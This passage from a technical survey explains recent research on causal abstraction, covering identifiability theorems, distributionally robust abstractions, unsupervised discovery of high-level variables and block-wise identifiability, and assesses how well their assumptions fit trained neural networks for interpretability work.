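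In a chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y where each variable after X1 equals the previous one plus noise, the solution is τ = (0, 0, 1) and ω = (1, 1, 1). We read the cause from X3 alone, because X1 and X2 affect Y only through it, but a shift to any of the three variables shifts the cause by the same amount. So even in an exact abstraction, the best place to read a variable can differ from the places where intervening on it works.

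Kekić and colleagues prove that the solution with one cause is unique, apart from its scale, when

- all the rules are linear and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped),
- the outcome does not feed back into its possible causes, and
- the interventions cover every possible cause.

The solution with the largest number of separate causes is also unique if no variable has effects on Y that cancel out along different routes. A fixed list of interventions must include at least as many independent shifts as there are variables. A vector of 4,096 activations therefore needs at least 4,096 independent shifts, which is easy on a computer but infeasible with patients.

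One experiment simulates a ball that starts in the left of two valleys and, because of friction, comes to rest in one of them. The interventions slightly change the ball's velocity at each moment, and the outcome is which valley it stops in. The ball's position near the end best predicts the outcome, but the learned cause depends mainly on the ball's position and velocity around the time it either crosses the hill between the valleys or fails to, when a push makes the most difference.

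In another experiment, four balls of unequal mass, joined by springs, move freely in two dimensions, and the outcome is the speed of their centre of mass along a diagonal. The method found two causes, the centre's horizontal and vertical velocity, and correctly weighted each ball's velocity in proportion to its mass. These results are encouraging because the method recovered known answers without using them. The first simulation is non-linear, so the uniqueness theorem does not cover it. The method also needs many runs, which can take a lot of computation in a large simulation.

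### Abstractions for a changed environment

An abstraction learned from one hospital's patients may fail at another hospital. Researchers call the distribution of background conditions the environment. An exact transformation only has to hold in one environment, while Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition requires the match in every environment, which no finite set of data can establish. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, propose a compromise, in which the abstraction should work in every environment within some distance ε of the one in the data. They look for the linear map T that achieves

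min over T of [ max over environments within ε of (average error over interventions) ].

The distance is a version of the Earth Mover's Distance. The method requires the causal graphs of both models and the pairing of their interventions.

Felekis and colleagues prove that a formula for choosing ε puts the true environment within range with a chosen probability. They also prove an upper limit on the worst error within that range. This limit depends on the error in the original data, the size of the allowed disturbance and how much T can amplify it.

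The first guarantee weakens quickly as the number of variables grows. With d variables and N samples, the required ε shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. That is 64 times as much for six variables and about 10^1233 times for 4,096 activations. To use the guarantee on a neural network, researchers would first have to reduce the activations to a few dimensions.

The table compares errors for three values of ε. At ε = 0, the method ignores changes in the environment.

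| Test | ε = 0 | ε from the theorem | Best ε tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery manufacturing data, with added noise | 320 | 297 | 268 |
| Coloured handwritten digits, with added noise | 22,201 | 215 | 48 |
| Simulated lung cancer data, with some interventions paired wrongly | 306 | 459 | 304 |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from the digits, where the best rival had an error of 471. On the battery data, the differences are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, about 150. In the third test, the theorem's ε did worse than no protection. The last column is optimistic because the researchers picked the best ε for each test after seeing the results, which someone facing a new environment cannot do.

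### Discovering high-level variables without a proposal

All these methods need someone to supply the groups, the outcome or the graphs. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* aims to learn the high-level variables from low-level measurements alone. Its central assumption is that the low-level variables affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors.

Suppose units x1 and x2 feed factor P, and units x2 and x3 feed factor Q. P affects y1 and y2, and Q affects y2 and y3. Someone who can measure only the units would see these effects:

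| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | yes | yes | no |
| x2 | yes | yes | yes |
| x3 | no | yes | yes |

x1 feeds only P, so its row shows exactly which outputs P affects. Similarly, the row for x3 shows which outputs Q affects. The paper calls units like x1 and x3 anchors. If x2 were the only input, we would know only that it affects all three outputs, and one factor would explain that as well as two.

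The paper's first theorem is that the factors form a valid abstraction of the low-level system in every environment. The second is that if every factor has an anchor among its inputs and another among its outputs, the low-level graph determines which units connect to which factors, up to the order of the factors. The third is that, in general, one can recover the factors' values only up to an arbitrary relabelling, but if each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs, only its scale and offset remain unknown.

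Unlike a constructive abstraction, this one allows a unit to belong to several factors. The drawback is that setting a unit may change only part of a factor's rule, so it need not correspond to setting the factor to a value.

The theorems build on an existing algorithm that learns the low-level graph, to which the researchers added a penalty for missing anchors. They tested it on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, using data both with and without interventions. When the rules from units to factors, the rules from factors to units, or both were linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. In one such group of tests, the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Randomly mixing the learned factors still gave correlations of 0.58 to 0.65, so the effective baseline is well above zero.

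They then trained five small networks to decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. People would usually check whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The algorithm received the activations of the 96 hidden units and looked for three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number is even. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the factors scored 0.55 for divisibility by 6, 0.32 for divisibility by 3, and at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 5, 7 or 11.

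The result for even numbers is good evidence that the algorithm found something real, but the result for divisibility by 3 is not. Divisibility by 3 is correlated with divisibility by 6, which is the network's final answer. If all numbers are equally common, a factor that carried only that answer would have a correlation of 0.63 with divisibility by 3, about twice the reported score. Comparing the factors with the irrelevant properties cannot reveal this problem, because those properties are unrelated to the answer. The researchers also did not intervene on the learned factors, so for now the test on these networks has the same weakness as a probe. They name steering experiments as a next step.

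### When only whole blocks are identifiable

Methods that learn variables from data often recover them only in blocks. For example, a method might establish that two coordinates together describe an object without determining what each coordinate means. Two training runs could then describe the same object with different coordinates. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* whether an abstraction built on one set of coordinates still holds in another.

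They start from an exact constructive abstraction in which each concept has its own block, and allow only interventions that set whole blocks. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every such abstraction exactly when it re-encodes each block separately, in any invertible way, and then rearranges the coordinates. The researcher must keep track of where each block has moved.

A change of variables that mixes two blocks can complicate interventions on a single concept. For example, let x1 and x2 be two bits, each its own concept, and define y1 as 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise, with y2 = x2. This loses no information, but setting x1 to 0 now means setting y1 equal to y2 rather than to a fixed value, so it is no longer an ordinary intervention on one variable. The first concept also now depends on both y1 and y2.

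The theorem shows which changes are always safe, but a change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. For example, if the first concept is whether x1 and x2 differ, flipping both bits whenever some third bit is 1 does not affect it.

For neural networks, the theorem supports treating the whole subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS) as the unit of explanation, rather than the individual directions in it. It also suggests a way to transfer an intervention between networks. Zaghw and colleagues tried this on small autoencoders trained on artificial data with two blocks of two coordinates. They edited a concept in one autoencoder and used fitted maps between matching blocks to make the same edit in others. The results were close to what the true data-generating rule would produce, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008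 for reconstruction without an edit.

The researchers included only four of the ten other autoencoders because the rest reconstructed the data too poorly. The autoencoders' structure also matched how the data were generated, and the researchers used labelled examples to find the concepts. The experiment therefore demonstrates the theorem under favourable conditions. Zaghw and colleagues list recovering the blocks and the abstraction from data among the main open problems.

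### Which assumptions hold in a trained network

| Assumption | Needed for | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The records include all common causes | *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* | True if they include the input. The 96 hidden units did not, and the digits affect every unit in the first layer. |
| Every independence in the data comes from the graph | *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* | Often false, because each layer is an exact function of the one before and effects can cancel out. |
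| Each factor has anchors | *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* | Doubtful where units represent parts of several concepts. |
| Linear rules and Gaussian noise | Uniqueness in Kekić and colleagues | False. The rules are non-linear, and the variation comes from the inputs. |
| No feedback from the outcome | Uniqueness in Kekić and colleagues | True within one run. When a language model writes text, each token becomes an input to later runs. |
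| A known diagram of the high-level variables | *Neural Causal Abstractions* | The architecture determines the possible arrows between units. The arrows between concepts are usually what researchers want to find out. |
| A separate block for each concept | Zaghw and colleagues | False for the onion code, where several variables share one line. |

Cancellation matters because a discovery algorithm that works from data could easily miss the small gap it leaves. In the hand-built equality network, the whole answer depends on a gap of one hundredth left after the subtraction.

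The assumption of a few factors is also hard to apply literally. In a fully connected layer, every unit has an arrow to every unit in the next layer. A single factor between the two layers would reproduce that graph but wouldn't help us understand the network. To find more structure, an algorithm has to ignore connections weaker than some threshold, which someone has to choose.

### What each field can use from the other

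Searching for the largest and smallest answers is probably the most useful idea for interpretability. Khanzadeh and colleagues look for interventions that separate the models on a given list, but this search would not need a list. After finding an alignment that passes its tests, researchers could train two more that pass the same tests but whose predictions for a new kind of swap differ as much as possible, and then run that swap. Such differences may be common, since small networks can have thousands of explanations that pass the same test.

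The work on changed environments suggests training an alignment for the worst case over several sets of prompts, rather than for the average over one set. This would not require the theorem about ε, which is impractical to apply to thousands of activations.

Neural networks can also serve as test beds for causal inference. A researcher could give a discovery method only a network's recorded activations, then intervene on the network to check the method's conclusions. Networks trained to follow a known algorithm, such as Sutter and colleagues' And-Or and And-Or-And networks, would be better for this than the divisibility networks, whose algorithm nobody knows.

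We can also create confounding by hiding part of the record. Suppose we give a method only the postcodes and decisions from the loan network and ask what share of applicants would get a loan if all had postcode A. These data are consistent with any answer from 45% to 95%. A sound method should report that the data don't determine the answer, and we can use the network to check that the true figure is 50%.

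Passing such tests would not be enough to trust a method in medicine, because researchers can measure a network's activations without error and know all its variables, but can do neither with patients. Failing would be more informative, since a method that cannot recover a known computation from perfect measurements is unlikely to do better with cells or people.
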